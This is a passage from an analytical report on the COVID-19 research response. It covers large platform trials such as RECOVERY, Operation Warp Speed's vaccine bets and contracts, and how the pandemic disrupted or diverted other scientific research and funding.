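| RECOVERY | 1,561 | 3,155 | 25.7% | over 99% |
| Solidarity | 947 | 906 | 10.2% | about 48% |
| REMAP-CAP | 61 | 81 | 27.5% | about 16% |

Solidarity's hydroxychloroquine comparison had over 1,800 patients, but so few of them died that the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a worthwhile benefit. Without RECOVERY, the case against the drug would have taken longer to settle.

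### Why other countries did not do the same

American officials recognized too late that they wanted a trial like RECOVERY. Woodcock said that the United States had needed a simple trial of existing drugs early in the pandemic (Pink Sheet, *US Needed Simple Pragmatic COVID-19 Trial For Repurposing Candidates, Woodcock Says*). In April 2020 the government and drug companies formed ACTIV, a partnership to choose treatments and write shared protocols. Its planners hoped to launch at least three platform trials within four or five months, by which time RECOVERY had its first results.

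Small trials had meanwhile taken many of the patients. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), a summary of a workshop held for the FDA, concludes that most of the larger American trials opened after others had used up the available patients and clinical staff. Woodcock called this "starvation in the midst of plenty". Trials competed for patients at major medical centres, while sick people elsewhere had no trial to join.

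The main problem for American trials was recruitment rather than design. In Hutchinson and colleagues' sample, 72% of late-phase trials with a US site met the criteria for good design, compared with 33% of those without one. But only 70% of all trials with a US site recruited successfully, compared with 82% elsewhere.

Individual researchers had little reason to give up their own trials. A doctor who leads a study of 100 patients can be the first author of a paper and use it to apply for grants. A doctor who enrols 100 patients in a national trial may be one name in a long list, though those patients contribute far more to medical knowledge. But Janiaud and colleagues suggest that many researchers ran small trials because they had no way to join a larger one.

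Ethics committees could have discouraged some of the duplication, but they usually judge one protocol at a time. A small trial of a fairly safe drug can look acceptable by itself even if a larger trial needs the same patients. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend that hospitals, states and national authorities rank competing trials. The ranking would have to be quick to avoid adding another delay.

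Britain's National Health Service made it easier to run one trial in many ordinary hospitals. The American system is more fragmented. Stern and Trusheim (2024) report in *Transformation of the Clinical Trial Enterprise* that scattered medical records and a lack of research in routine care left the United States dependent on evidence from Britain, Israel and other countries. Their report draws on published work and interviews with 24 experts, so it describes how people in charge of trials saw the problem but does not measure how much each obstacle mattered.

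Platform trials did not always avoid these problems. Researchers registered 58 COVID-19 platform trials between January 2020 and May 2021, compared with 16 platform trials for all diseases from 2001 to 2019. Dozens of platforms can compete for patients just as small trials do. Only 16 of the 58 had added a treatment, according to their registry entries. Stern and Trusheim also found that some platforms were much faster than others, which they attribute to differences in design, management and technical systems.

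### The case for smaller trials

A country that puts most of its patients into one trial depends heavily on the committee that chooses which drugs to test. If the committee overlooks the best drug, hospitals that follow its list won't test it. RECOVERY and Solidarity together gave hydroxychloroquine to about 2,500 patients, and both also tested lopinavir–ritonavir without finding a benefit.

Separate teams tried a wider range of drugs. Maguire and colleagues counted 109 drugs and advanced therapies in the early registrations, 62 of which appeared in only one study arm. But if that arm has 67 patients, researchers will probably miss the benefit of a drug that prevents a quarter of deaths, so the separate trials effectively tested fewer drugs than the count suggests. A committee that picks the wrong drug for a large trial can at least find out quickly and move on. The Pharmaceutical Journal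 suggests that ruling out treatments may have been the more important achievement of the large trials.

Another objection is that patients and doctors in RECOVERY, Solidarity and REMAP-CAP knew who was receiving which drug. Hutchinson and colleagues counted a trial as well designed only if it was double-blind, so all three would have failed. Knowing the treatment can influence when a doctor sends a patient home or how a patient describes the symptoms. It is much less likely to affect whether someone records a death, though doctors might still care differently for patients who did not get the new drug. An open trial that counts deaths is therefore easier to defend than one that relies on judgements about recovery. Only 14% of the trials in Janiaud and colleagues' survey had death as a main outcome, while 59% used no blinding.

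The large trials were slower to help people outside hospital. ACTIV's first priority was hospital patients, and companies with drugs for mild illness or prevention struggled to find out how to test them, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. Britain had a separate platform, PRINCIPLE, for older people treated in the community. But trials of early treatment need many more participants to detect an effect on deaths, because most people with mild illness recover anyway. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* found only three trials with death as a main outcome that could detect even a halving of the risk if 2% of the controls died.

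Researchers also failed to build large shared trials for preventive drugs. *Chemoprophylaxis trial designs in epidemics* (Manoharan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2021) examined 76 studies of these drugs from the first 21 weeks of the pandemic. One had an adaptive design, and none was clearly a platform trial. If 10% of unprotected people became infected, about two-thirds of the studies would have been too small to detect a halving of the risk, and 97% would have been too small to detect a 30% reduction. Vaccines arrived before most of this work could make much difference.

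The best argument for small trials is that without them, large trials might have no new drugs to test. Researchers have to find a safe dose of a new drug before thousands of people take it, and 58% of the trials in Hutchinson and colleagues' sample were in these earlier phases. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that many drugs got stuck after the first phase because their developers could not get them into larger trials.

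Small trials are nevertheless a poor way to choose drugs for larger trials based on deaths. Suppose researchers test drugs in trials with 67 patients per arm and advance any drug with fewer deaths than its control group. With a 20% death rate, about 78% of drugs that prevent a quarter of deaths would pass, but so would about half of the useless ones. Small trials are more informative about doses, common side effects and the amount of virus in the body, which researchers can study without waiting for rare events.

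RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP were still recruiting in 2025, testing treatments for influenza and other causes of pneumonia. Keeping a platform open between pandemics costs money, but it gives the organisers hospitals and staff that can switch to a new disease. The Reagan-Udall Foundation recommends keeping such networks "warm" for that purpose.

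## Operation Warp Speed and parallel vaccine development

RECOVERY could start quickly because it tested drugs that factories were already making. In the spring of 2020 no factory was making a COVID-19 vaccine, and companies normally wait for trial results before paying for large-scale production. Operation Warp Speed, which President Trump announced on 15 May 2020, was meant to remove that wait. The US government paid vaccine companies, or promised to buy from them, so that they would prepare factories while running trials. It wanted 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

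### The six candidates

The health and defence departments ran Operation Warp Speed together. Its scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, had worked in the pharmaceutical industry for 30 years. In an interview republished by 1619 Education, he recalled asking cabinet members and the president's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, whether anyone would interfere with his work. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, found it unclear exactly how the programme set its priorities. Most of the money went through BARDA, a small agency that develops medical products for emergencies. By April 2021, BARDA had COVID-19 contracts worth $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines.

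The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists the selection criteria for vaccines in its report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). A candidate needed promising early data on safety and efficacy. It also had to be able to enter a large efficacy trial between July and November 2020, and its manufacturer had to be capable of making more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

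Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn planned to back two candidates on each of four technologies, according to their article, as excerpted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. The government announced six candidates on three technologies. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein. A viral-vector vaccine delivers such instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. Only the protein technology had a track record in licensed vaccines, according to GAO.

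The awards below are the first production agreements, each for 100 million doses, as listed in GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021):

| Company | Technology | Production award | Payment before authorisation | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | No | 11 December 2020 |
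| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | Yes | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion, August 2020 | Yes | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | Yes | Never |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | Yes | July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | Yes | Never |

Including money for development, the initial awards came to $12.8 billion. By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion.

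AstraZeneca's vaccine succeeded outside the United States, and Britain authorised it in December 2020. Sanofi and GSK had to delay large-scale manufacturing after disappointing early trials, and European regulators did not approve a version of their vaccine until late 2022. The FDA restricted Janssen's vaccine in 2022 because of rare blood clots.

### What Pfizer did and did not receive

The US government agreed in advance to buy 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine at $19.50 each if the FDA authorised it, and to pay only as Pfizer delivered them. It gave Pfizer no money to develop the vaccine, run trials or build factories. If Pfizer stopped development because of poor safety or efficacy data, the government could end the agreement at no cost. The government ordered another 100 million doses in December 2020 and 100 million more in February 2021.

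Like the other five companies, Pfizer also had priority access to scarce supplies under the Defense Production Act. Its German partner BioNTech, which had designed the vaccine, received development money from the German government.

The other companies accepted government officials in their factories, but Pfizer did not have to. The others also agreed that if they decided to stop production, they would license their vaccines to another manufacturer that would supply the government. The defence department failed to get Pfizer to agree to this.

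Moderna depended much more on public money. It received $430 million for development in April 2020, and its production contract paid it for reaching milestones even if the vaccine later failed. The contract also added $3 to the price of $12.25 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021, which it did six weeks early.

### Running the steps at the same time

Vaccine developers usually finish one stage before paying for the next, because later stages cost more and developers can stop spending if a vaccine fails. Companies in Operation Warp Speed overlapped the stages. GAO found that at least half began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines made with the same technology.

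Every company that had reached phase 3 trials, which test in large groups whether a vaccine prevents disease, started them before its phase 1 safety trial was complete. Each company still checked safety first by collecting data on side effects and antibodies from a small group. One company spent three weeks reviewing its results before moving to phase 3, a review that might normally take six months.

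Manufacturing at risk, which means making a product before anyone knows whether it works, saved more time. If a factory needs six months to reach full production and the trial results are four months away, a company that waits for the results will reach full production in ten months, while one that starts now will get there in six. If the vaccine fails, the company must throw away what it made. But manufacturing early puts no trial participant in danger and does not weaken the evidence.

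Other shortcuts left questions unanswered. One company did not look for the smallest effective dose and recognised that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed. The Pfizer and Moderna trials also could not show how well a single dose worked, because nearly everyone received two. An answer to either question might have let governments protect more people in early 2021, when vaccine was scarce.

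At authorisation, researchers had followed participants in those two trials for a median of two months after the second dose. A full licence typically requires at least six months of follow-up. Yet a longer trial would probably not have revealed the clots linked to Janssen's vaccine. American regulators recommended pausing its use in April 2021 after six reported cases among about seven million doses, and a trial with tens of thousands of participants would almost certainly miss a risk that small.

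Production was slower than promised. Slaoui had predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury called too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By 31 January 2021 Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses. One factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week, and too few plants could fill vials. By late March the total had reached 226 million doses, including Janssen's.

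### Six bets on one protein

A portfolio is a set of research projects funded together and judged by the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose that six vaccines each have an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

Now suppose that a shared flaw sinks all six a quarter of the time, and that each vaccine otherwise has a 40% chance. Each still has a 30% chance overall, because 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. But the chance of at least one success falls to

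0.75 × (1 − 0.6⁶) = 72%.

Adding more vaccines with the same flaw could never raise it above 75%.

All six vaccines in the programme trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein, so they would probably have failed together if immunity to the spike had given little protection or had made later infections worse. Using three technologies protected the programme against other problems, such as mRNA not working in people or a manufacturing process that could not be scaled up.

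Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, built shared failures into a model that they used to advise governments. A candidate succeeded only if nothing went wrong at any of four levels. Success included making the vaccine on a large scale soon enough to matter. These are their assumptions from August 2020 for a candidate in phase 3:

| Probability of no fatal problem | mRNA | Viral vector or protein |
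|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19 vaccines in general | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With the technology | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| With the particular version of the technology | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| With the individual candidate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall chance of success | 22% | 29% |

These figures allow a comparison of portfolios. Suppose all six candidates are in phase 3 and those using the same technology use the same version of it. With two candidates on each technology, the chance of at least one success is about 74%. With six mRNA candidates it is only 43%, because a single problem with mRNA would make all six fail.

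The two mRNA vaccines nevertheless reached Americans first. This doesn't show that the model's lower odds for them were wrong, since events with a 22% chance often happen. But a committee that had backed only the technology with the best record would have missed both vaccines.

### The case for more candidates and more factories

In January 2021 the pandemic was killing about 300,000 people a month and reducing world output by roughly $500 billion a month, according to Ahuja and colleagues. Vaccine makers could collect only a tiny part of the value of ending the pandemic sooner. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that raising the world's vaccine capacity in January 2021 from two billion to three billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion. At $15 a dose, the companies would have earned about $30 billion more, less than 2% of that value. A company that considers only its own profits will therefore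 build too little capacity.

Governments did pay for extra capacity, but Ahuja and colleagues thought they should have paid for much more:

| Capacity built before approval | US vaccination complete | Benefit to the US | World vaccination complete | Benefit to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | October 2021 | – | September 2022 | – |
| Actual | July 2021 | $390 billion | June 2022 | $1,606 billion |
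| Recommended | March 2021 | $557 billion | October 2021 | $2,749 billion |

The recommended capacity would have saved the United States four months and the world eight. Dividing the extra benefit by those months gives a value of about $42 billion a month for the United States and $143 billion a month for the world. Both figures are much lower than the monthly cost of the pandemic, partly because Ahuja and colleagues assumed that vaccinating the people at highest risk first brings most of the benefit.

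In their model, the best strategy was to fund many candidates, including some still at an early stage. A rough calculation with the earlier shared-flaw example shows why. Suppose one success secures the whole $390 billion for the United States, and each candidate costs $2.1 billion, the average of the six initial awards. An eighth candidate would raise the chance of success by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth $3.3 billion. A ninth would add 0.5 points, worth about $2 billion, which is less than it costs, so the government should stop at eight. If the candidates' results were independent, it should fund twelve. Both eight and twelve are probably too low, because a second or third successful vaccine also means more doses.

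Ahuja and colleagues found that rich countries should back more vaccine candidates than poor countries, which should invest only in those most likely to succeed. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists, recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that the group advised rich countries to spend $100 billion or more in total, and that officials everywhere reacted with "sticker shock".

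Ahuja and colleagues were evaluating their own advice, and their estimates depend on how quickly money could have produced more vaccine. Many experts thought production had hard limits, in which case a larger order would mostly move one country ahead of another in the queue. The economists found that the net global benefit was about twice as large if supply could expand easily. They point out that capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, but shortages of materials and of plants to fill vials suggest that money alone could not have removed every bottleneck.

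They also considered how governments should pay. Suppose two companies each need $1 billion for a factory, and that one has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%. A government that pays only for success must offer the weaker company $5 billion for it to break even. If it can't tell the companies apart, it has to offer both the same amount, so it should expect to pay $5 billion in total. Paying for both factories up front costs $2 billion.

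Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay most of the cost of factories in advance. They also recommended that companies bear some of the cost, so that those with no realistic chance of success would not apply, and that companies earn more for delivering quickly. Pfizer's success without advance payments is only weak evidence against this advice. Pfizer was large enough to finance its own factories, and it still did not build enough to supply the world in 2021.

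### Why the vaccines came so quickly

Much of the scientific work was finished before Operation Warp Speed began. Researchers studying MERS, another coronavirus disease, had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Others had spent decades making mRNA that cells would accept without a harmful reaction. The US military's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million for its mRNA technology in 2013, and Janssen had already used its viral vector for an Ebola vaccine. Gross and Sampat think such earlier investments were crucial.

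The virus also turned out to be a fairly easy target. Most people recover from COVID-19, so the immune system can clearly defeat the virus, which it rarely does with HIV. Five of the programme's six vaccines eventually protected people in large trials. If each had a 30% chance of working, the probability of five or more successes would be about 1% with independent results and 3% in the shared-flaw example. Each vaccine's true chance of working was therefore probably better than 30%. Ahuja and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated the odds, although their definition of success also required fast production, which Novavax did not achieve.

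High infection rates shortened the trials. Researchers can't compare the vaccine and placebo groups until enough participants fall ill. If they need 150 cases among 20,000 people who received a placebo, the trial takes six weeks when 0.5% of them fall ill each month and 15 months when 0.05% do. Pfizer's trial reached 170 cases by mid-November 2020, with 162 in the placebo group and eight in the equally large vaccine group. The efficacy was therefore 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

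The companies also knew what they had to prove. In June 2020 the FDA told them that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. Researchers testing treatments had no such common standard, and many measured different outcomes.

These explanations account better for the discovery of a vaccine and the short trials than for the number of doses. Pfizer and BioNTech developed their vaccine without American development money, and China and Russia produced their own, so a COVID-19 vaccine would almost certainly have existed without Operation Warp Speed. The programme probably made the most difference by financing companies that could not have built factories alone and by starting production early. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that early capacity ended the US vaccination campaign three months sooner. But they compare it with having no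 early capacity, and Pfizer built some at its own expense, so the programme itself probably saved less time.

### Slower progress on new drugs

The search for new drugs produced less than the vaccine effort. The treatments that saved the most lives in the first year were old ones, such as dexamethasone. Companies developed antibodies against the virus fairly quickly, but these were not widely used by December 2020, and new variants later made many of them ineffective. The FDA authorised Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill, in December 2021, a year after it authorised the company's vaccine.

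Part of the reason may be that governments spent much less on drugs than on vaccines. Gross and Sampat also found no organization in the United States that looked for gaps in drug research or prevented duplication, as Slaoui's team did for vaccines. Drugs were also a harder scientific problem. Vaccine designers knew the spike's genetic sequence in January 2020 and could insert it into technologies they already had. Chemists looking for an antiviral pill have to find a molecule that blocks the virus, reaches the right tissue and does not harm the patient. Pfizer developed Paxlovid relatively quickly because it could build on a compound it had designed during the SARS outbreak.

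### Access, secrecy and later vaccines

Gross and Sampat call the programme an "America First" approach, with contracts that put the United States near the front of the queue for vaccines. By June 2022 only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course of vaccination. Ahuja and colleagues argue that large orders from rich countries can help everyone, because factories built to fill them can then supply other countries sooner. That works only if the orders lead to new factories. If a company promises the same output to several countries, the poorer ones wait longer.

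Officials told GAO that the programme's priority orders for vaccine materials were beginning to divert supplies from producers of other life-saving products, including the seasonal flu vaccine. The health department attributed the shortages mainly to worldwide demand.

Outsiders had trouble judging the deals because the full contracts were not public. The government made about $8.8 billion of its first $13 billion in commitments through flexible agreements whose terms it negotiated separately with each company. This probably saved time. Auditors published the main terms in April 2021, too late for anyone to object before the government signed. Critics might have objected, for example, that the licensing clause did not let the government bring in another manufacturer merely to increase supply or because a company had raised its price.

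Other critics say the government neglected the next generation of vaccines. The first vaccines prevented severe illness well but were much less effective at stopping infection by later variants. A nasal vaccine might block the virus where it enters the body, and a vaccine aimed at features common to many coronaviruses might work against future variants. Slaoui's criteria ruled out most such projects because they could not have entered large trials by November 2020.

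That was a reasonable rule for an emergency programme, but the government could have funded slower projects separately. It did not announce a large programme for them until April 2023, when it committed $5 billion to Project NextGen. In 2025 it cut funding for mRNA vaccines.

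## What other research lost

COVID-19 research could have diverted researchers, grants and journal space from other science, just as urgent orders for vaccine materials may have left less for the makers of other medical products. Disruption is the harm from closed laboratories, closed schools and paused trials, which would have happened even if nobody had studied the virus. Either diversion or disruption could explain a fall in papers on kidney disease, but the remedies differ. A funder can limit diversion by protecting the budgets of other fields, but that doesn't help scientists who can't get into their laboratories.

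### Research time in April 2020

For *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues emailed 400,000 scientists in the United States and Europe on 13 April 2020. Within a week, 4,535 people who held faculty posts or led research projects had answered in full. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Research time fell by 24% and accounted for most of the lost hours, while teaching time fell by only 2%.

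Biochemists, biologists and chemists reported losing 30–40% of their research time. Mathematicians, computer scientists and economists lost the least. But the change in research time varied far more within fields than between them, and about a fifth of all respondents were doing more research than before.

Having a young child made a bigger difference than any other personal characteristic. Scientists with a child under five reported a decline about 16 percentage points larger than otherwise similar colleagues did. Women reported a decline about 4 points larger than men in the same circumstances did. Whether a scientist's institution had closed explained little, perhaps because 91% of institutions had closed.

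Only about 1% of the people emailed answered the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. Parents who had lost the most time could be overrepresented because they had a strong reason to answer, or underrepresented because they had the least time to do it.

### Projects that never started

When the same research group surveyed another 6,982 scientists in January 2021 for *Loss of New Ideas*, working hours had nearly recovered, to an average of about two hours a week less than before the pandemic. But 27% of the scientists had started no new project in 2020, compared with 9% in 2019.

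The roughly one-third who had worked on COVID-19 reported almost no change in their publications, submissions or new projects. The others reported these changes from 2019 to 2020:

| Scientists who did not work on COVID-19 | Change |
|---|---|
| New publications | −9% |
| New submissions | −15% |
| New projects | −36% |

The losses are larger at earlier stages of research, so most of the effect on publications would be delayed. Suppose a laboratory starts three projects a year, and each leads to a paper three years later. If it starts only two in 2020, it will still publish three papers a year through 2022, then two in 2023. Its output may even rise at first if its members use the lockdown to write up old data.

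The projects lost by scientists who did not work on COVID-19 are mainly evidence of disruption, because these scientists diverted none of their own time to the disease. They could still have lost a collaborator or a grant to the pandemic effort. Diversion is more likely among scientists who did work on COVID-19. They started about as many projects as usual, but some were on the new disease, so they probably started fewer on their old subjects. The survey does not show how many fewer.

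By January 2021, the loss of new projects was similar in nearly all fields, so laboratory scientists were no longer much worse off than others. Gao and colleagues suggest that causes common to all fields, such as stress and the lack of face-to-face meetings, mattered more by then than access to equipment.

### Topics unrelated to COVID-19

The main evidence for diversion comes from Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, the published version of their earlier study. They followed 28,318 PubMed subject headings month by month through 2019 and 2020. As before, they measured how closely a heading was related to COVID-19 by the share of its 2020 papers that also had a COVID-19 heading. For ageusia, the loss of taste, the share was 96%. They then compared headings below 20% with those above 80%, and their coefficients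 imply these changes after January 2020:

| | Unrelated headings | Most related headings, relative to unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | −10% | 6.6 times as many |
| Papers weighted by the journal's citation rate | −16% | 8.7 times |
| Publications on clinical trials | −24% | 2.1 times |
| Papers that list a grant | −13% | 3.5 times |
| Papers that list a grant from before 2019 | −23% | 3.1 times |

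In a second version of the model, papers on unrelated topics fell by 12%, and by 19% when weighted by journal.

Riccaboni and Verginer again interpret the fall as displacement, but only the last column gives a difference-in-differences estimate. The column for unrelated headings compares those headings before and after the pandemic began, so lockdown is an equally good explanation. The printed equation also has a separate term for each of the 24 months, so it is unclear whether the fall is measured between two years or between two particular months.

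The total number of papers can also rise when the average change across headings is a fall. If one heading grows from 1,000 papers to 1,100 and another shrinks from 10 to 7, the total rises by 97, but averaging the two changes on a log scale gives a fall of 12%. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* (Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) counted English-language papers in all subjects and found 7% more journal articles on topics other than COVID-19 in 2020 than in 2019. It identified COVID-19 papers by title alone, so the count of other articles includes some about the disease that didn't name it in the title.

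### A comparison that could show diversion

To separate the two effects, researchers need fields that lockdown disrupted equally but that differed in how easily their scientists could turn to COVID-19. Here is an invented example, with the change in papers on other subjects:

| | Could easily turn to COVID-19 | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory fields | −15% | −10% |
| Desk-based fields | −7% | −2% |

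Within each row, the fields that could turn to COVID-19 lost 5 points more than those that could not, which is the effect of diversion. Within each column, the laboratory fields lost 8 points more than the others, which is the extra disruption from closed laboratories. A fall in a single box could come from either cause.

Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas (2023), in *Collateral damage*, used a design fairly close to this one. They counted articles from 2015 to 2021 for 14 medical keywords, such as stroke and tuberculosis, and 14 from other sciences, leaving out articles that mentioned COVID-19. Publication growth fell significantly for six of the medical keywords and ten of the others, and the average slowdown did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = 0.11). If diversion was the main problem, growth should have slowed more in medicine.

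This points towards disruption, though not very firmly. With only 28 keywords, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Some of the non-medical fields, such as computing and psychology, could also contribute to COVID-19 research, so diversion may have affected them too. Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas add that most articles from 2020 and 2021 relied on data collected before the pandemic, so diversion might take longer to appear.

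The evidence for diversion is better for journal space. In Riccaboni and Verginer's data, output on unrelated topics fell more when papers were weighted by how often their journals are cited, so the remaining papers appeared in less cited journals on average. Editors giving their pages to COVID-19 would explain that, but laboratory closures don't obviously explain it. Riccaboni and Verginer also cite a study which found that leading clinical journals published fewer other articles as they published more on COVID-19. But a good paper displaced from a leading journal usually appears elsewhere, so the displacement harms its author more than it harms science.

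### Trials for other diseases

Clinical trials could suffer because hospitals were short of staff and many patients stayed away. Sponsors had suspended about 1,200 trials by July 2020, according to a count that Riccaboni and Verginer cite. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on research activities* reports that more than 1,500 academic trainees in Britain moved entirely to clinical work. Protecting other research budgets would not have kept them in research, because they left to treat patients.

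Yet the number of new trials for other diseases fell only slightly. Agarwal and Gaule (2021), in *What Drives Innovation?*, found that researchers worldwide started 38% more trials in 2020 than in 2019, including 1,433 for COVID-19. From April to December, they started only about 5% fewer trials for other diseases than in the same months of 2019. IZA World of Labor's *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation* puts the fall over the whole year at less than 2%. On this evidence, COVID-19 trials mostly added to the total instead of replacing other trials.

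The 24% fall in trial publications does not contradict this. A trial published in 2020 had usually started years earlier, so the fall probably reflects delays in finishing, writing up or publishing. *Global Association of the COVID-19 Pandemic With Pediatric Clinical Trial Publication* cites a 69% drop in new trials for other diseases in the United States, which is harder to reconcile with Agarwal and Gaule's count. The two figures differ so much that they probably cover different months or different kinds of trial. Agarwal and Gaule's count may also understate the damage, because trials that start do not always find patients.

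### Who paid for COVID-19 research

Hill and colleagues found that COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a grant. Consistent with this, Riccaboni and Verginer found that, relative to unrelated topics, the number of papers on the topics most related to COVID-19 grew 6.6-fold, while the number listing a grant grew only 3.5-fold, so the share with a grant roughly halved.

Much of the work must therefore have been paid for in other ways, most likely through the salaries of university staff and hospital doctors. A doctor describing the patients on one ward needs time more than a grant. New grants were also slow to arrive. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, normally takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. But even papers written without a grant took time that researchers could have spent on something else.

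Some scientists used grants they already had for COVID-19 research. Riccaboni and Verginer conclude that such grants paid for most of it, but their data do not show this. Papers listing an older grant grew more slowly than COVID-19 papers as a whole, and many listed no grant at all. The 23% fall in older grants among unrelated papers is also weak evidence that grants were diverted to COVID-19 research, since grants from before 2019 run out anyway.

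Funders differed in how much money they moved to COVID-19 research. *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (2021) concludes that the NIH diverted only a small fraction of its budget, and Congress gave it extra money for the disease. Britain's national research funder let scientists repurpose existing grants. Cancer Research UK, a charity, cut its research funding by $54 million because donations had collapsed. That money was lost to disruption rather than diverted to COVID-19 research, though the effect on cancer researchers would have been the same either way.

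### Fast Grants

Some private donors tried to get money to scientists sooner. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, which they describe in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*. Scientists could apply if they ran their own laboratory or research programme and were already working on COVID-19. The form took less than half an hour to fill in. The first applicants had a decision within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks.

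The founders expected a few hundred applications but received 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in all. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read them. At least three reviewed each successful application, but they did not have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought well worth funding. The founders made over 260 grants in 2020 from a fund of more than $50 million, or about $190,000 each. Recipients had to post their results as open-access preprints and send a one-paragraph update every month.

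When the founders later surveyed the recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. One recipient, the Yale team behind the COVID-19 saliva test SalivaDirect, could not get timely money from its own university.

The 64% is probably too high, because recipients had reason to be grateful and could only guess what would have happened without the grant. The founders do not say how many people answered, and they concede that most recipients might have found the money eventually. They estimate that Fast Grants brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a grant would be more convincing, because it would show how many went ahead anyway.

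Even a perfect answer to the survey question would leave out what other research lost. If a grant made a COVID-19 project possible, the scientists who did it had less time for something else. The recipients already worked on COVID-19. Without the grants, some might have done a different COVID-19 project, and others might have gone back to their usual subjects.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has two programmes that can skip outside peer review and usually pay within a month, compared with 9 to 12 months for a typical federal grant. The Institute for Progress's *How the NSF moved faster than the NIH* reports that the agency awarded more of these fast grants during the pandemic while its total spending stayed about the same. Other projects therefore got less money, unless the fast grants replaced slower ones for the same work.

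Fast Grants paid for several American drug trials, but very few took place, usually because ethics boards and other university offices were slow to approve them. Quick funding decisions may favour well-known institutions. The founders did not score applicants' institutions, yet a large share of the grants went to the top twenty universities. Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that the scheme worked in the pandemic but argue that making such funding the norm would have serious drawbacks.

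### Whether the losses lasted

If scientists started fewer projects in 2020, growth in publications should have slowed a few years later. Whitaker and colleagues' counts are consistent with that. Journal articles on subjects other than COVID-19 rose by 4.9% in 2021 but only 0.3% in 2022. Whitaker and colleagues describe a sharper slowdown, with the monthly total growing by 7,260 papers each month in 2019 and by 1,385 afterwards. But the 2019 figure implies about 80,000 more papers in December than in January, in a year that averaged about 303,000 a month. Growth that fast could hardly have continued, so 2019 is a poor baseline.

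Publications in individual fields also fell later. Based on the numbers in *Genomics of Brain Disorders 4.0*, they fell between 2021 and 2023 by 17% for cardiovascular disease, 12% for genomics, 11% for diseases of the nervous system and 7% for cancer. The delayed loss of projects may be part of the reason. However, 2021 was probably an unusually productive year, because scientists published what they had written during lockdown, and COVID-19 papers in these fields were becoming rarer by 2023. The declines therefore do not show that these fields produced less than they would have without the pandemic.

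*The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) notes that little is known about the longer-term effects on productivity. The most direct test would be to check whether the scientists in the January 2021 survey who started fewer projects published less from 2023 onwards.

The clearest sign of a lasting loss is in clinical trials, especially those for children. In 2022, publications on all trials were still down 12.9%, and those on children's trials were down 35.8%. The gap between the two had been widening, with no sign of recovery.

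## What remained after the emergency

Other research lost projects and trials to the pandemic, and COVID-19 research might have become a lasting field in exchange. Besides many papers, a field needs people who stay when they could leave, money set aside for the subject, journals or meetings for exchanging results, posts for training newcomers, and shared methods and equipment. Without these, a topic can shrink quickly, because the people who wrote the papers have other work to return to.

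A core of specialists and some very useful methods remain from the surge in COVID-19 research. Most of the two million people who published on COVID-19 probably worked on it only briefly, and much of the funding was temporary.

### The fall in publications

COVID-19 accounted for 4.3% to 4.6% of new scientific publications for a year after the peak in September 2021. Ioannidis and colleagues found that its share then fell steadily to 1.9% in July 2024, a drop of 60%. Recorded deaths fell faster, and by the summer of 2023 they were more than 95% below their last peak, in February 2022.

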